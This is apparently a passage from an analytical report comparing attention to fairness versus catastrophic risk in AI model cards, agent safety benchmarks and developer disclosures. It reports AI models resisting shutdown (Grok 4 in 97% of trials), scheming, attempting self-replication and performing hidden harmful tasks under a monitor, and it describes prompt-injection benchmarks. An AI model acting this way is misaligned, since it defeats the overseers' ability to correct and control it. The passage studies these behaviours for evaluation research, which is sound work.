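The fairness and safety categories in the first two rows don't match the definitions used so far, so their similar percentages don't show a near tie. The 44% includes toxic language, while discrimination, misrepresentation and unequal performance between groups account for about 32%. In the second row, nearly all of the 37% is about lack of capability or robustness, such as a model that can't handle texts longer than 128 tokens (pieces of words). AI pursuing its own goals makes up less than 1%.

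So developers wrote about faults they could see while building and using their models, whether those faults were unfair or just inconvenient. This fits the prediction that, within each property, easily observed problems get the most attention. Compared with the incidents, developers said least about malicious use, where the harm depends on what someone else chooses to do.

AI pursuing its own goals is also rare among recorded incidents. But we can't judge from incident figures how much attention catastrophe deserves, because a database of past incidents leaves out disasters that haven't happened yet.

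Hugging Face is also better evidence about ordinary developers than about the few companies whose models could cause catastrophic damage. Many of its models are small, modified copies of other models, and a hobbyist who adapts one to sort film reviews has no reason to discuss nerve agents. Rao and colleagues found that the share of model cards with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, perhaps because more developers were building on existing models.

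### Newer tests for AI agents

The zeros for evading oversight and self-replication are out of date for AI research as a whole. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) identifies 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 that test how safely AI agents behave when they can use tools, run code or act in some other environment.

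Six of the 40 are mainly about autonomy and human control, and all six appeared in 2025 or 2026. RepliBench has 86 tasks that test whether an agent could copy itself across computers, for example by obtaining a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. SHADE-Arena gives agents a hidden harmful task to complete while a monitor watches. A third benchmark tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials to see whether they would interfere with being shut down. Grok 4 did so in 97% of its trials.

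These tests are of the kind that the six older benchmarks lacked. They also show that researchers can study loss of control without waiting for a disaster, by giving a model an opportunity to misbehave. A high rate of misbehaviour is easy to measure, but a low rate doesn't rule out rare failures or show that the model would act the same way elsewhere. In one study of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 3%.

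Li and colleagues' review shows which security and safety topics researchers prefer to study, but not whether fairness gets more attention than safety, because they deliberately excluded tests of bias in text.

| Main subject | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Risks from several agents interacting | 9 |
| Attacks on memory or stored information | 7 |
| Autonomy and human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Hidden instructions in documents or web pages | 5 |
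| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal by breaking rules | 4 |
| Physical and other real-world surroundings | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

Some benchmarks have more than one main subject. The zero in the last row is the most relevant to the gas leak. Li and colleagues use this category for failures that need no attacker, such as an agent acting on something it has hallucinated, or a small early mistake that grows over many steps. Seven benchmarks touch on such failures, but none is mainly about them. In 17 of the 40, the difficulty comes from a malicious user or malicious content in the agent's surroundings.

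When an agent has too much text to remember, its software may summarise the older parts. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", the agent may start deleting files without asking. Li and colleagues report that this ordinary failure has already happened in practice, but they found no benchmark that tests for it, even though seven cover memory. Researchers may prefer to test attacks because they can score the result clearly by checking whether the agent obeyed the hidden instruction.

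Even the risks that many benchmarks cover get fairly limited tests. In 34 of the 40, agents work in a simplified closed environment, and only one benchmark uses live systems. Twenty-four measure safety alone, so an agent that refused every request could look perfectly safe. Only two of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed weight failures by severity. In most of the others, deleting a draft can lose an agent as many points as emptying a bank account.

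Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Grok 4.20 ranked last at refusing harmful requests but first on AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey instructions hidden in emails and other data.

Part of this result looks suspicious, however. The paper reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for every attack in AgentDojo but resisted all 50 in InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. The two tests use different attacks, which could explain the gap, but someone may also have read AgentDojo's scores backwards. In that case, the rankings would agree better than the paper reports. Either way, if a regulator asked only for "a safety benchmark result", a company could choose a flattering one.

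### What the largest developers report

The companies that build the most capable models are the hardest case for the prediction, because they can afford to test for almost anything and their models are the most likely to contribute to a catastrophe. If these companies tested whatever was easiest to check, their reports should be full of bias statistics.

They aren't. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read what developers had published with 186 model releases and scored how much each said about seven social impacts. A score of 0 meant nothing at all, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result. These are the average scores for six well-known developers on the three impacts closest to fairness:

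| Developer | Bias and stereotypes | Unequal performance between groups | Sensitive content, such as hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.45 |

Reporting on bias has also become less thorough. Weighted by the number of models, the quarterly scores for bias reporting averaged 0.94 in 2022, 0.87 in 2023, 0.58 in 2024 and 0.57 in the first nine months of 2025. New developers who never reported much could account for some of that fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for instance, described its bias tests well for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

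The scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company might run thorough bias tests without publishing them. Interviews with ten people at AI developers suggest unpublished testing isn't the whole explanation. One said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another said bias depends on context and that no good tests for it exist.

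Fairness is harder to audit in a general-purpose model than in a hiring tool. A hiring tool selects people, so an auditor can compare selection rates across groups. A general-purpose model might both write poems and assess loan applications, and it has no selection rate until somebody uses it to select people. Its score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, is easy to obtain but may be weak evidence of how it would treat job applicants.

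Outside researchers filled some of the gap. Their evaluations scored 2.64 on average across the seven impacts, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. The comparison favors outside researchers because Reuel and colleagues found many of the outside studies by searching for papers on these subjects, and a published paper about bias will naturally describe its tests in detail. Still, university research is often more informative than a developer's own reports about whether a popular model is biased.

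Reuel and colleagues didn't score tests for dangerous capabilities. They examined reports from joint evaluations with Britain's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded these reports because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. So leading developers let specialists test for dangerous capabilities, and the EU's Code now asks companies that sign it to do the same. Together with the thin reporting on bias, this suggests that the largest developers may well put more visible effort into dangerous capabilities than into fairness. That would contradict the main claim for the developers where catastrophic risk matters most.

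None of these research teams scored both kinds of test in the same documents, so their findings don't prove the claim. The next step is to apply the 0-to-3 scale to dangerous-capability tests in recent system cards, the long reports that many developers publish with their models. If tests for biological weapons and loss of control scored well above the bias scores of 1.47 for OpenAI and 1.22 for Anthropic, the claim would be false for those companies. If both kinds of test scored about 1, the more likely problem would be that developers disclose too little about everything.

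One interviewee said developers often run an evaluation only if it helps sell the product, affects a business figure or satisfies a regulator. Another said companies focus on toxic language because they worry about their reputations. In the multitask model, each of these motives raises the reward for a task, and a large enough reward can lead a company to choose a harder test. Governments and specialist evaluators now ask about dangerous capabilities, but the Code lets each provider decide whether bias in its general-purpose models is a serious enough risk to evaluate.

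Demand for evidence therefore matters at least as much as ease of checking. New York's hiring audits also suggest this, since even a simple ratio often went unpublished when nobody insisted on seeing it. But people mostly demand evidence about dangers they have already identified. The companies' safety frameworks contained very little about searching for unknown risks, and the agent benchmarks similarly do little to test for failures that happen without an attacker.

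### Why the counts don't measure effort

The number of questions in a benchmark is a poor measure of the work it takes to run. BBQ has 58,492 questions and RepliBench has 86 tasks, but a company could spend far more on RepliBench. A developer can run BBQ with a short script and score the answers automatically, while a single self-replication task may require engineers to build a closed network, watch the agent for hours and debate what its behaviour means. None of the studies had data on budgets or staff time, so they can't show that work on bias took staff away from work on catastrophic risks.

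The dates also make it hard to tell whether a law affected the results. Rao and colleagues took their copy of Hugging Face in July 2024, before any of the AI Act's duties applied. Reuel and colleagues finished collecting reports in October 2025, only about two months after the duties for new general-purpose models began. The average score for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, but the third quarter included just 11 models, and a few careful developers could have produced the whole increase.

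The new benchmarks on human control appeared around the same time as the Code of Practice. Researchers may have built them because regulators wanted such tests, or because agents had become capable enough for the tests to be worth running.
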